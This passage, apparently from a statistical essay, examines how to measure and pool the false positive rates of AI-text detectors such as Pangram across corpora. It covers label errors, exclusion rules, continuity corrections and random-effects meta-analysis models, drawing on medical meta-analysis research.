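Gemini 4 Carbon had wrongly flagged 1 of the 9,687 older documents. It flagged about four of the 812 articles (0.5%). Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 0.1% on the older documents to 3.4% on the articles, or about 28 of them. Desai and colleagues warn that these may not be false positives, because nobody verified who wrote the articles and newer AI models may have written some of them.

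Pangram's record makes this plausible. It caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written texts in the main collection. If it caught the same share of AI-written news articles, it missed about six in addition to the 188 it found. Those six could account for all four of Gemini's flags. Pangram would have to have missed 13% of the AI-written articles to account for all 28 of Claude's. That is not impossible, since it missed about 10% of the passages in Epoch AI's test, where AI models imitated particular authors.

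The same data can't measure Pangram's false positive rate on recent news, because Pangram supplied the labels. Any human article it wrongly flagged is among the 188 counted as AI-written, so its false positive rate on the 812 is zero by definition.

Old texts may also be easier to classify because they contain clues to their age. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than AI writing tools in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. Desai and colleagues therefore replaced every year with 2026 in 190 documents. The verdicts of three leading models, including Claude, changed no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 18 verdicts on the writing from human to AI, compared with 9 when the text stayed the same. The check did not include Pangram. If a detector relies on such clues, a clean result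 on old texts would understate its false positive rate on new ones.

To account for the gap between old and new texts, the researchers who studied web pages used a model that lets each detector's false positive rate change once after 2021. They could not measure the change, so they chose a prior for it. For a detector with a rate of 4.5% on the old pages, the prior gives a 95% probability that the later rate is between about 1.7% and 11%. The width of this range is a judgement, but assuming no change would also be a judgement, and a less cautious one.

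### Which texts count as human

Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of the 11,689 documents labelled as fully human before computing false positive rates. They removed all non-English documents because they suspected that some were machine-translated. They also removed "dirty data", such as old web pages with added AI-written summaries.

The exclusion greatly reduced the number of flags. On all 11,689 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon judged 99.7% correctly, which means roughly 30 to 40 flags. Only one of these was among the 9,687 documents that remained. Pangram judged 99.9% of all the documents correctly, which means between 6 and 17 flags, but it flagged none of those that remained. If both Pangram figures use the same cutoff, all its flags were on excluded documents.

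If the excluded documents contain machine-written text, the flags were correct and the exclusion was right. If people wrote them, Pangram's upper bound on the full set would be between 0.10% and 0.22%, three to seven times the bound from the clean result. The appendix explains the exclusion but not whether the researchers had already seen the detectors' verdicts. Removing all non-English documents is safer than removing individual suspicious ones, because the rule does not depend on whether a detector flagged a particular text. But a rule can still favour the detectors if someone chooses it after seeing which texts were flagged. Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram's developer, which is another reason to state whether the rule or the verdicts came first.

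Even with the exclusion, the result applies only to English. It provides no bound for the other languages in the collection, and Emi's list gives higher rates for Wikipedia articles in Spanish, Japanese and Arabic than for those in English.

### How a few wrong labels decide the result

Wrong labels matter so much because good detectors make so few errors. Let *m* be the share of supposedly human texts that AI actually wrote. The detector flags human texts at its false positive rate and AI texts at its true positive rate, so the expected share of flags is

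(1 − *m*) · false positive rate + *m* · true positive rate.

The table applies this to 10,000 texts labelled as human and a detector that has an actual false positive rate of 0.01% and catches 97% of AI texts.

| AI texts wrongly labelled as human | Expected flags | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98% |

Ten wrong labels in 10,000 make the detector look ten times worse than it is. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 500 of the same texts, and ten wrong labels would add only about nine more. Testers therefore need cleaner labels as detectors improve. For instance, Pangram's "AI" verdicts on 0.1% of the 2022 admissions essays could all be correct if one applicant essay in a thousand was AI-written.

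Wrong labels of this kind can add flags but can't hide false positives, because a detector that wrongly flags human texts will do so whether or not the corpus also contains some AI texts. They therefore don't undermine a clean result, provided nobody used the detector to help clean the corpus. A test with a few flags is harder to interpret, because each flag could be a detector error or a wrong label.

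Testers naturally want to recheck flagged texts, and some of those will turn out to be mislabelled. But rechecking only the flagged texts and removing the doubtful ones pushes the measured false positive rate towards zero. A tester who finds three flags in 9,687 texts and removes all three as probable AI writing will report an upper bound of 0.031%. If the three texts were human-written after all, the bound should be 0.080%.

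It is safer to decide which texts to exclude before running the detector. If doubts come up later, the tester can report the bound with and without the disputed texts. For the 20,100 old web pages, the bound is 0.031% if both of Pangram 4's flags were errors and 0.015% if both pages contained early AI writing.

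## Combining counts from corpora of very different sizes

Several teams have tested Pangram on texts that people almost certainly wrote, and a reader may want to combine those tests into a single false positive rate. This section uses the five results below as an example. They come from different versions of the detector and different kinds of text, so the combined figures only illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate any product's accuracy.

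| Test | Human-written texts | Number of texts | Wrongly flagged | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four kinds of benchmark text | 200 | 0 | 1.49% |
| Karr and colleagues | Research abstracts, 2013–15 | 306 | 0 | 0.97% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Six genres, half of it novels | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Desai and colleagues | English documents from public datasets | 9,687 | 0 | 0.031% |
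| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Web pages from before 2022 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.031% |

Four common methods of combining these results give four different rates. The table shows how much weight each method gives to each test.

| Method | 0/200 | 0/306 | 0/1,992 | 0/9,687 | 2/20,100 | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five rates | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.0020% |
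| All errors divided by all texts | 0.6% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 0.0062% |
| The same, without the clean tests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.0100% |
| Inverse-variance method, 0.5 added to clean tests | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 0.0218% |

The highest of the four rates is eleven times the lowest, although all four come from the same two errors in the same 32,285 texts. A university that checks 100,000 human-written papers would expect 2, 6, 10 or 22 false flags, depending only on the method.

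### Averaging the rates

The average gives the five observed rates equal weight, so a test on 200 texts counts as much as one on 20,100. Four of the rates are zero, so the average is a fifth of the rate on web pages.

The result therefore depends heavily on where the errors fall. If both had been among the 200 benchmark texts, the average would be 0.2%, a hundred times higher. Dividing all errors by all texts would still give 0.0062%.

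If all five corpora had the same true rate, the unweighted average would be unbiased but very imprecise. Its variance is proportional to the sum of 1/*n* over the five tests, divided by 25, and the smallest tests contribute most of that sum. For these sizes, the average is only as precise as a single test on about 2,800 texts, which is less than a tenth of the number tested.

### Adding up errors and texts

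The second method treats the five tests as one large test. It follows from the binomial model if every corpus has the same true rate *p*. The probability of the five results together is then proportional to

*p*² · (1 − *p*)^32,283,

because there were 2 errors and 32,283 correct results in total. This expression is largest at *p* = 2/32,285, which is the summed rate. How the texts were divided into tests makes no difference.

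The method needs no correction for clean tests and gives an exact upper bound of 0.0195%. The bound for the web pages alone is 0.031%, so adding the 12,185 texts from the clean tests lowers it by more than a third.

The weakness of the sum is that small corpora hardly affect it. If Pangram had flagged 2 of the 200 benchmark texts (1%), the summed rate would rise only from 0.006% to 0.012%. Someone who wanted to use the detector on such texts would learn almost nothing about the problem from the sum.

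### Leaving out the clean tests

Some analysts leave out tests with no errors because their formulas can't handle a zero. Here that removes 12,185 correctly judged texts and raises the rate from 0.0062% to 0.0100%.

Leaving out clean tests inflates the estimated error rate much more when all the tests are small. Suppose a detector has a true rate of 0.01% and ten teams each test it on 1,000 texts. On average, nine of the ten tests will be clean. Any test with an error has an observed rate of at least 0.1%, so an analyst who keeps only those tests will overestimate the rate at least tenfold. The analyst is selecting tests by their results, as a developer does by publishing only clean ones, but the bias is upward instead of downward.

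### The inverse-variance method

Medical researchers usually combine studies by weighting each one by 1 divided by its variance, so that more precise studies count for more. With proportions they often work on the log-odds scale, where a rate *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This spreads out rates near zero, so that a normal distribution fits them better.

For *k* errors in *n* texts, the variance of the log-odds is approximately

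1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*).

When errors are rare, the second term is tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of errors. This makes sense when there are some errors. Two errors in 200 texts and two in 20,000 suggest very different rates, but the proportional uncertainty is about the same for both.

When a test has no errors, the log-odds and the variance are both infinite. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the number of errors and the number of correct results. The table shows the calculation for the five tests, with the correction applied only to those with no errors.

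| Test | Rate after correction | Log-odds | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/200 | 0.249% | −5.99 | 2.005 | 0.499 |
| 0/306 | 0.163% | −6.42 | 2.003 | 0.499 |
| 0/1,992 | 0.025% | −8.29 | 2.001 | 0.500 |
| 0/9,687 | 0.005% | −9.87 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 2/20,100 | 0.010% | −9.22 | 0.500 | 2.000 |

The weighted mean of the log-odds is −8.43, or a rate of 0.0218%. Each clean test has a variance of about 2, whatever its size, because its corrected count of 0.5 false positives contributes 1/0.5 = 2. The clean test on 200 texts therefore gets about the same weight as the one on 9,687, and the smaller test's corrected rate is 48 times as high.

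The correction also adds half an error to each of four tests, which raises the total from the two errors the detector made to four. Simply adding up the corrected counts would give a rate of 4/32,289, or 0.012%. The rest of the increase to 0.0218% comes from the weights.

A rate of 0.0218% doesn't fit the data it summarises. A detector with that true rate would make about seven errors in 32,285 texts on average, and the chance of two or fewer would be only 3%.

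Two changes to the example show how the method goes wrong:

- If we remove the clean test on 200 texts, the combined rate falls from 0.022% to 0.015%. Including a test without errors therefore makes the detector look worse.
- If we split the clean test on 9,687 texts into ten nearly equal parts, the combined rate rises to 0.039%. The detector and the texts are the same, but there are now more clean tests, each with its own half error.

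The constant 0.5 is a convention. The combined rate is 0.045% with a constant of 1 and 0.0099% with a constant of 0.1. As the constant approaches zero, so does the weight of the clean tests, and the combined rate approaches the rate without them.

The inverse-variance method overstates low rates even when every test finds errors. Suppose a detector makes 1 error in one test on 10,000 texts and 4 in another of the same size. Adding the counts gives a rate of 0.025%. The inverse-variance method gives 0.030%, because it weights the second test four times as heavily for having four times as many errors. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, explain that on the log-odds scale the estimate and its variance both depend on the error count, and that the resulting correlation biases combined results.

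### What medicine has found about continuity corrections

Most medical research on continuity corrections concerns comparisons of two groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who took a placebo. In these comparisons, the correction can create a difference that isn't in the data. Suppose a detector flags none of 100 essays by English learners and none of 300 by native speakers. Adding 0.5 to the counts of flagged and unflagged essays in each group makes the odds of a false flag 0.5/100.5 for learners and 0.5/300.5 for native speakers. The odds are about three times as high for learners only because fewer of their essays were tested.

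*What to add to nothing* (Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert, 2004) proposes corrections that avoid this problem. One adds a number to each group's counts in proportion to the group's size. In the example, it would add 0.25 to the learners' counts and 0.75 to the native speakers', making the odds equal.

The fixed correction still stayed in use, partly because some software applies it by default. One such program is RevMan, the software of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the correction matters in *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials*. They reanalysed the data from 885 Cochrane meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several trials) with seven methods. Some of the trials had no events in one of their two groups.

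Tsujimoto and colleagues ran the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the counts of all trials into one odds ratio, with and without the fixed correction. They also ran a logistic regression, which needs no correction. In about 30% of the meta-analyses, the two Mantel–Haenszel odds ratios differed by a factor of more than 1.25. This difference doesn't show which result was closer to the truth, but Tsujimoto and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the fixed correction biases estimates.

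The 30% can't be applied to false positive rates, because a single rate involves no comparison between groups. The correction can push a comparison either way, but it always raises the estimated rate of a rare error, since it adds errors to tests that had none. Many analysts leave out trials without events in either group, which contain little information about which treatment is safer. Leaving out a clean detector test would discard strong evidence that errors are rare.

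Two of the findings about patients also apply to corpora. Adding a fixed constant to the counts makes a small group look worse than a large one with the same clean result, and an analyst can avoid this problem with a method that uses the counts directly.

### The double-arcsine transformation

Many analysts have tried to avoid the continuity correction by using a different scale. The most popular is the double-arcsine transformation, which the statisticians Murray Freeman and John Tukey published in 1950. For *k* errors in *n* texts, it computes

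*t* = arcsin √(*k*/(*n* + 1)) + arcsin √((*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1)),

with a variance of about 1/(*n* + 0.5).

The variance depends only on the number of texts, which the tester knows in advance, and the formula works for zero errors. Lin and Xu think the stable variance is probably the main reason for the method's popularity. They searched Google Scholar for each year from 2000 to 2019 and found that a growing number of meta-analyses used the method.

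In the example, the weights are now sensible, since the test on 9,687 texts counts 48 times as much as the one on 200. The transformed values are harder to interpret:

| Test | Transformed value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0/200 | 0.0706 | 200.5 |
| 0/306 | 0.0571 | 306.5 |
| 0/1,992 | 0.0224 | 1,992.5 |
| 0/9,687 | 0.0102 | 9,687.5 |
| 2/20,100 | 0.0222 | 20,100.5 |

The transformed value of a clean result depends on the size of the test. The clean test on 1,992 texts has almost the same transformed value as the test with two errors in 20,100 texts. An analyst therefore needs to know the number of texts in a test to convert its transformed value back into a rate.

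The weighted mean of the five values is 0.0192, but no single number of texts belongs to it. For low rates, the formula for converting it back is approximately

*p* = (*t* − 1/(*Nt*))²/4,

where *N* is an "overall sample size" that the analyst has to choose. Lin and Xu list four choices that researchers have used: the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of the sizes, and the inverse of the variance of the combined result.

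| Choice of overall sample size | *N* | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 560 | 0.14% (not valid) |
| Geometric mean | 1,884 | 0.0018% (not valid) |
| Arithmetic mean | 6,457 | 0.0031% |
| Inverse of the variance | 32,288 | 0.0078% |

The first two rates are not valid because the combined value is below the minimum for a test on *N* texts, which is the value for a clean test. For 560 texts the minimum is 0.042, and the combined value is 0.0192. The expression in brackets is then negative, but squaring it removes the sign, so the result looks like an ordinary rate. A carefully written program would report an error or a rate of zero.

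The two valid choices still differ by a factor of 2.5. Lin and Xu mention an alternative: converting the result as if it came from a simpler arcsine transformation that doesn't need *N*. In the example, that gives 0.0092%. They warn that this may be less accurate, and that none of the choices of *N* is easy to justify.

The problem is small when the tests have similar sizes, because the means are then nearly equal. In the example, the largest corpus has 100 times as many texts as the smallest, so the harmonic mean is less than a tenth of the arithmetic mean. Lin and Xu still consider the transformation useful for showing the results of individual studies, but to combine studies they recommend models that work directly with the error counts. The simplest such model assumes one true rate for all corpora and estimates it as total errors divided by total texts. Random-effects models extend it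 by allowing each corpus its own true rate.

### When adding up is right

Adding the counts is correct if all the tests used the same detector version, the same threshold and the same population of texts, and if the texts are distinct and independent of each other. The tests then amount to a single larger test, and the binomial bound applies to the total.

The five tests don't meet these conditions. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2, the study of web pages tested Pangram 4, and Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1. The definitions of a flag also differ. The study of web pages counted every "mixed" verdict as a flag, while Desai and colleagues flagged a text if its AI share was at least half, with AI-assisted passages counting for half their length. Desai and colleagues also drew their documents from 24 public datasets, so some of those documents may be in the other corpora too.

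Two tests on research abstracts come closer. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts, with an exact two-sided interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Adding the 306 clean abstracts from Karr and colleagues gives 1 error in 5,306 texts and lowers the one-sided upper bound from 0.095% to 0.089%. This very small improvement depends on assuming that the update from 3.2 to 3.3.2 did not change the error rate on abstracts.

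Even when two tests use the same detector version, their combined rate may not be useful. Epoch AI's 495 clean passages and the 5,000 abstracts both come from tests of Pangram 3.3.2. Combining them gives a rate of 0.018%, but that rate describes a mixture of 91% abstracts and 9% Epoch AI passages, which hardly anyone needs to check.

A pooled false positive rate depends on the mix of texts, as the model card for Pangram 3.3 shows. Masrour and colleagues list the false positive rates of one version on twelve corpora of human writing, with 600 to 166,194 texts in each. The rates range from 0.00% on speeches and film scripts to 0.49% on poetry. They imply roughly 190 errors in 473,826 texts, or about 0.04%. Poems make up less than 3% of the texts but account for about a third of the errors. How-to articles make up 35% of the texts, probably because they were easy to collect.

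Someone who uses the detector should weight its rates by the mix of texts they will test. If *w* is the share of each kind of text and *p* the detector's false positive rate on that kind, the overall rate is the sum of *w* · *p* over all kinds. Suppose a literary magazine receives equal numbers of poems and long stories. The model card gives a rate of 0.01% for long creative writing, and the magazine's overall rate would be about 0.25%, six times the rate from the summed counts. A magazine that receives only long stories would have a quarter of the rate from the summed counts.

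The study of web pages uses the same idea to estimate how much of the web contains AI writing. Its sample deliberately includes many pages from rare kinds of website, such as the few hundred best-connected domains, so the study weights each kind of page by its actual share of the web. This method is called poststratification.

Weighting each kind of text by its share of actual use makes the limits of small tests visible. Suppose a user's texts are split equally among the four kinds on which Pangram had a clean result. If the true false positive rate is the same for all four, the upper bound after 12,185 clean texts is 0.025%. If the rates may differ, all the errors could be in the kind with only 200 test texts. The upper bound for that kind is 1.49%, and it makes up a quarter of the user's texts, so the overall bound is 0.37%, fifteen times as high.

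### Adding a million texts

Developers can test their detectors on far more texts than outside researchers usually do. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, the advertised one mistake per 24,000 documents. The developer's model card lists 41 errors in 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. We take these counts from Utomo (2026), who quotes them in *Pangram 4*, a review of the detector on the blog of a company that sells AI writing software. The table shows the effect of adding this result to the five tests.

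| Method | Five tests | With the million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the rates | 0.0020% | 0.0023% |
| All errors divided by all texts | 0.0062% | 0.0042% |
| The same, without the clean tests | 0.0100% | 0.0042% |
| Inverse-variance method, 0.5 added to clean tests | 0.0218% | 0.0048% |

The rates now differ by a factor of two instead of eleven. Three of the four methods give almost the same result, but only because the new corpus dominates them, with 97% of all the texts and 41 of the 43 errors. The average differs because it gives the million-text corpus the same weight as each of the other five.

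The agreement therefore doesn't show that the combined rate applies to all the corpora. If Pangram had wrongly flagged 10 of the 200 benchmark texts, or 5%, the summed rate would rise only from 0.0042% to 0.0051%. The results of the other three methods would change in different ways, but someone who looked only at the summed rate would probably not notice the errors on the benchmark.

The result on a million texts is still useful for English web text, because it puts the upper bound on Pangram 4's false positive rate there at about 0.005%. It also agrees with the outside test on old web pages, since a detector with a true rate of 0.0041% would make two or more errors in 20,100 texts about 20% of the time.

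A developer can also change the summed rate by choosing which corpora to add. The model card, as Utomo quotes it, lists a second corpus of 996,273 human texts in 104 languages, with 14 errors. Including it lowers the summed rate from 0.0042% to 0.0028%, but the error rate for people who write in English stays the same. The summed rate is also too low for people who write in Ukrainian. Their false positive rate is 0.0361%, the highest of any language in the model card and about 13 times the summed rate.

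## Models that let the error rate differ between corpora

Random-effects models give each corpus its own true error rate, so they have to estimate how much the rates differ. The precision of that estimate depends more on the number of corpora than on the number of texts.

### One bad genre in ten

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human texts in one out of every ten genres and 0.01% in the rest. If users submit all genres equally often, the detector's average false positive rate is 0.21%. A tester picks five genres at random and collects 2,000 human texts from each. The chance that all five have the low error rate is 0.9^5, or 59%.

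The detector has a 22% chance of making no errors on the 10,000 texts. The usual upper bound would then be 0.03%, a seventh of the true average. If the detector's error rate were 0.21% on every genre, the chance of no errors would be less than one in a billion.

The 59% depends only on the number of genres, so collecting 20,000 texts from each genre would not lower it. The zero-error formula applies to genres as it does to texts. If a share *s* of all genres is bad, five random genres are all good with probability (1 − *s*)^5. Setting this to 5% gives *s* = 45%, so after five clean corpora, up to 45% of genres could still be bad.

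| Genres tested, all clean | Share of genres that could still be bad (95% upper bound) | Chance of missing every bad genre if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.2% |

Each corpus only has to be large enough to expose a bad genre. At a false positive rate of 2%, 200 texts produce at least one error 98% of the time. If the tester spread the 10,000 texts over 50 genres, with 200 from each, the chance of seeing no error from a bad genre would fall from 59% to 0.6%.

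The bound assumes that the tester draws genres at random from everything users submit. But testers use genres for which old human texts are easy to find, and the developer probably trained the detector on the same genres, so the share of bad genres among the untested ones could be higher than the bound.

### The binomial-normal model

The calculation above sorts genres into good and bad, but real rates vary continuously. The most common model for this is the binomial-normal mixed model, also called random-effects logistic regression. Its inputs are the number of errors *k* and the number of texts *n* for each corpus. For corpus *i* it assumes

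*k*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ),

ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *μ* + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *τ*²).

The first line is the binomial model from before, with a separate rate for each corpus. In the second line, the log-odds of these rates follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ* (tau). If *τ* is zero, all corpora have the same rate and the model gives the summed rate.

To fit the model, software averages the probability of each corpus's result over all possible values of *u*ᵢ, weighted by the normal distribution. This average has no exact formula, so the software computes it numerically. It then multiplies the averages for all corpora and searches for the *μ* and *τ* that make the product largest.

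Converting *μ* back into a rate gives the rate of the median corpus, which is lower than the average rate. When errors are rare, the average is about exp(*τ*²/2) times the median, or about three times the median when *τ* = 1.5.

Dexter, Sondekoppam and Bayman (2025), in *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity*, show how much this matters. They reanalysed 74 studies of patients who had received an ultrasound-guided nerve block to estimate how often nerve problems lasted more than 48 hours. Many of the studies had no such cases.

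| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Double-arcsine transformation | 0.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| Binomial-normal model, median study | 0.61% | 0.34–1.07% |
| Originally published analysis | 1.2% | 0.9–1.5% |
| All cases divided by all patients | 1.67% | 1.54–1.80% |
| Binomial-normal model, average over studies | 2.17% | 1.06–3.27% |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven. The two from the binomial-normal model measure different things, and a hospital predicting how many patients will have nerve problems needs the average.

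The summed rate has by far the narrowest interval relative to the rate, because its method ignores the differences between studies. Dexter and colleagues simulated 60 groups with strongly varying rates and found that such intervals contained the true rate only 24% of the time, compared with 95% for the binomial-normal model.

### Why clean corpora need no correction

The binomial-normal model needs no correction for clean corpora because it takes the log-odds only of the true rates, which are above zero. The inverse-variance method needs one because it takes the log-odds of observed rates, which can be zero. In the binomial-normal model, a clean corpus contributes the probability of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is defined for any *p*.

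This also gives clean tests sensible weights. At a true rate of 0.02%, a test on 200 texts is clean 96% of the time and one on 9,687 texts is clean 14% of the time. A clean result on the small test is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.02%, while a clean result on the large one is fairly strong evidence. The half-error correction gave both tests the same weight.

In such a model, the fitting procedure determines the weights. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, describe the procedure as a series of weighted averages whose weights change at each step, with more informative studies gaining weight. They call it a misconception that stating the weights explicitly makes a method sound.

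If *τ* is large, corpora of different sizes are weighted more equally than when their counts are added together. A test on 20,000 web pages measures the rate on web pages precisely, but it is only one draw from the distribution of rates. Equal weighting therefore makes sense if the true rates vary, the corpora are large enough to measure them, and the aim is to describe a typical corpus. The simple average of the five Pangram tests showed why it makes little sense if the rates are all the same.

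### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model uses the same inputs but draws the rates themselves from a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), with no log-odds. This makes the probability of *k* errors in *n* texts an exact formula:

P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) · B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)/B(*a*, *b*),

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in any statistics program. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the model estimates it directly and not the median. When errors are rare, the standard deviation of the rates is about the average divided by √*a*, so a small *a* means large differences between corpora.

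In the example with one bad genre in ten, the standard deviation is 2.9 times the average, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.12. A beta-binomial model with this *a* and the same average rate gives an 11% chance that five corpora of 2,000 texts are all clean. That is half the correct figure of 22%, because a beta distribution is smooth and the example has only two kinds of genre. A binomial model with a single rate is off by a factor of more than a hundred million.

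Another variant assumes that some studies form a separate group in which events never happen. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ZIBGLMM*, built such a model for drug trials, because trials with no events may differ systematically from the others. A detector could similarly have genres in which it never produces false positives, but it is hard to tell a rate of exactly zero from one of 0.001%.

### Pooling both error rates together

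Medical researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test usually pool sensitivity (here, the share of AI texts that the detector catches) and specificity together. Their bivariate model uses one binomial distribution for each and assumes that the two log-odds in a corpus come from a joint normal distribution:

(logit sensitivityᵢ, logit specificityᵢ) ~ Normal((*μ*_A, *μ*_B), Σ),

where "logit" is short for log-odds and Σ contains the variance of each and their covariance. The model therefore has five parameters, and its inputs are four counts per corpus: flagged and unflagged AI texts, and flagged and unflagged human texts.

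The two measures often move in opposite directions, for example when a tester lowers the threshold. The same can happen at a fixed threshold in a genre whose texts all score high, whoever wrote them. The covariance measures this tendency, so an analyst can use it to describe which combinations of error rates to expect in a new corpus.

Estimating it requires corpora with both human and AI texts. The admissions essays from 2020 include no AI texts, so they provide no information about it. Someone who only needs the false positive rate can pool that rate alone with the binomial-normal model.

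### How the models do in simulations

Researchers compare the methods on simulated data, because nobody knows the true rates behind real data. They choose the rates, generate data from them and check which methods recover those rates.

*Simulation-Based Comparison of Methods for Meta-Analysis of Proportions and Rates* (Trikalinos, Trow and Schmid, 2013), a report for a US government health agency, simulated 792 scenarios with 1,000 meta-analyses each. The true average ranged from 0.1% to 50%, and each meta-analysis combined 5, 15 or 30 studies of up to 1,000 patients. The report drew the true rates from beta and uniform distributions to avoid favouring the binomial-normal model, which assumes a different distribution. Another 792 scenarios for events per unit of time gave very similar results.

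The table shows each method's average estimate divided by the true rate, for five studies whose true rates average 0.1% and vary widely. A perfect method would score 1. The last column shows a hybrid that uses the binomial-normal model when the software finds a solution and the summed rate when it doesn't.

| Patients per study | Log-odds with continuity correction | Arcsine transformation | Runs in which the binomial-normal model converged | Binomial-normal, converged runs only | Hybrid |
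|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–50 | 15.5 | 0.24 | 16% | 5.9 | 0.94 |
| 51–200 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Mixed | 7.0 | 0.74 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 201–1,000 | 1.7 | 0.56 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The hybrid was closest to the truth in three of the four rows, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 96–99% of the time. Trikalinos and colleagues recommend models that use the binomial distribution directly and advise against methods that need a continuity correction. The choice of method matters less once each study has at least five expected events, but tests of good detectors rarely produce that many errors.

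The convergence rate in the first row is low because most of the simulated meta-analyses contain no events. The five studies have 171 patients in total, so at a true rate of 0.1%, about 84% of the meta-analyses have none. The model converged in the remaining 16%. One event in 171 patients is already a rate of 0.58%, almost six times the true one, so the converged runs overestimate the rate. Keeping only these runs has the same effect as leaving out clean tests.

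The hybrid's good results depend on how much the rates vary. In the scenarios with large differences, the standard deviation of the rates was half the average. If one genre in ten is bad, it is 2.9 times the average, so falling back on the summed rate is much riskier. The binomial-normal model also did worse with five studies of mixed sizes and an average rate of 5%, where its intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time.

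Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*, compared seven versions of the bivariate model, from the full one with five parameters to one with two. They used 54 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each, and every dataset had 5, 10 or 20 studies of 20 to 200 patients.

The full model often failed to converge, especially with few studies and a very accurate diagnostic test. When it did converge, it often estimated the correlation between sensitivity and specificity as exactly −1 or +1, a sign that the data contained too little information to estimate it. Pooling sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its own binomial-normal model, was among the most reliable choices when studies differed. Models that assumed no differences between studies gave intervals that were much too narrow.

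Takwoingi and colleagues also report that, when studies differed, all seven models produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely for specificity, the measure that matters for false accusations. Their simulated diagnostic tests had specificities of 86% and 94%, far below those of the better AI-text detectors. Higher specificity leaves fewer false positives from which to estimate the error rate, so the models would probably perform worse on these detectors.

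In *Synthesis of evidence from zero-events studies*, Xu, Furuya-Kanamori and Lin (2021) simulated trials comparing two groups, including trials with no events in either group. The beta-binomial model was one of the two best methods that work directly with the counts. The binomial-normal model did well only if the trials didn't differ much. A method with a continuity correction did well even when the trials differed, provided that the two groups were of similar size. That last result doesn't apply to a single false positive rate, which has no second group to balance the correction.

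### When every corpus is clean

None of these models can estimate anything if no corpus contains an error. In the binomial-normal model, clean results become more probable as the average rate falls, so the best fit is an average rate of zero, where any value of *τ* fits equally well. Some programs stop with an error message, while others return a *τ* of zero or a tiny rate that depends on when the search ended.

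Takwoingi and colleagues describe six studies of CT scans for a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Across the six studies, the scans raised no false alarm in any of the 167 patients without a fracture. The bivariate model failed with every setting they tried. They concluded that a model that assumes no differences between studies was valid, because all six had a specificity of 100%.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Each study had about 28 patients without a fracture, and a scan with a false positive rate of 5% would produce no false positives in 28 such patients 24% of the time. The true rates in the six studies could have been quite different. Dexter and colleagues warn against this inference and advise analysts with many clean groups to take the variation between groups from earlier research or assume that it is large.

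*Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a review of heart problems in children after Covid-19, covers ten groups of patients, seven of which had no cases. I², the usual measure of differences between studies, was 0%, but the review did not treat this as evidence that the groups had the same rate.

A Bayesian version of the model always gives an answer, because it starts with priors for *μ* and *τ*. If every corpus is clean, the data provide little information about *τ*, and its posterior stays close to the prior. In the example with good and bad genres, suppose five corpora are clean and each was large enough to expose a bad genre. The probability that the next genre is bad is then 1/7, or 14%, with a uniform prior on the share of bad genres, 8% with the Jeffreys prior, and 7% with a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of one bad genre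 in ten.

An analyst can base the prior for *τ* on a detector's record with other kinds of text. In Emi's list of Pangram's false positive rates for 22 kinds of writing, the highest rate (recipes) is 575 times the lowest nonzero rate (business reviews), a gap of 6.4 in log-odds. The largest and smallest of 22 values drawn from a normal distribution are on average 3.8 standard deviations apart, which puts *τ* at roughly 1.7. This estimate is rough because the list reports several rates as 0.0% and the developer chose the categories. It is still better than setting *τ* to zero, since the listed rates clearly differ.

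### The average corpus and the next one

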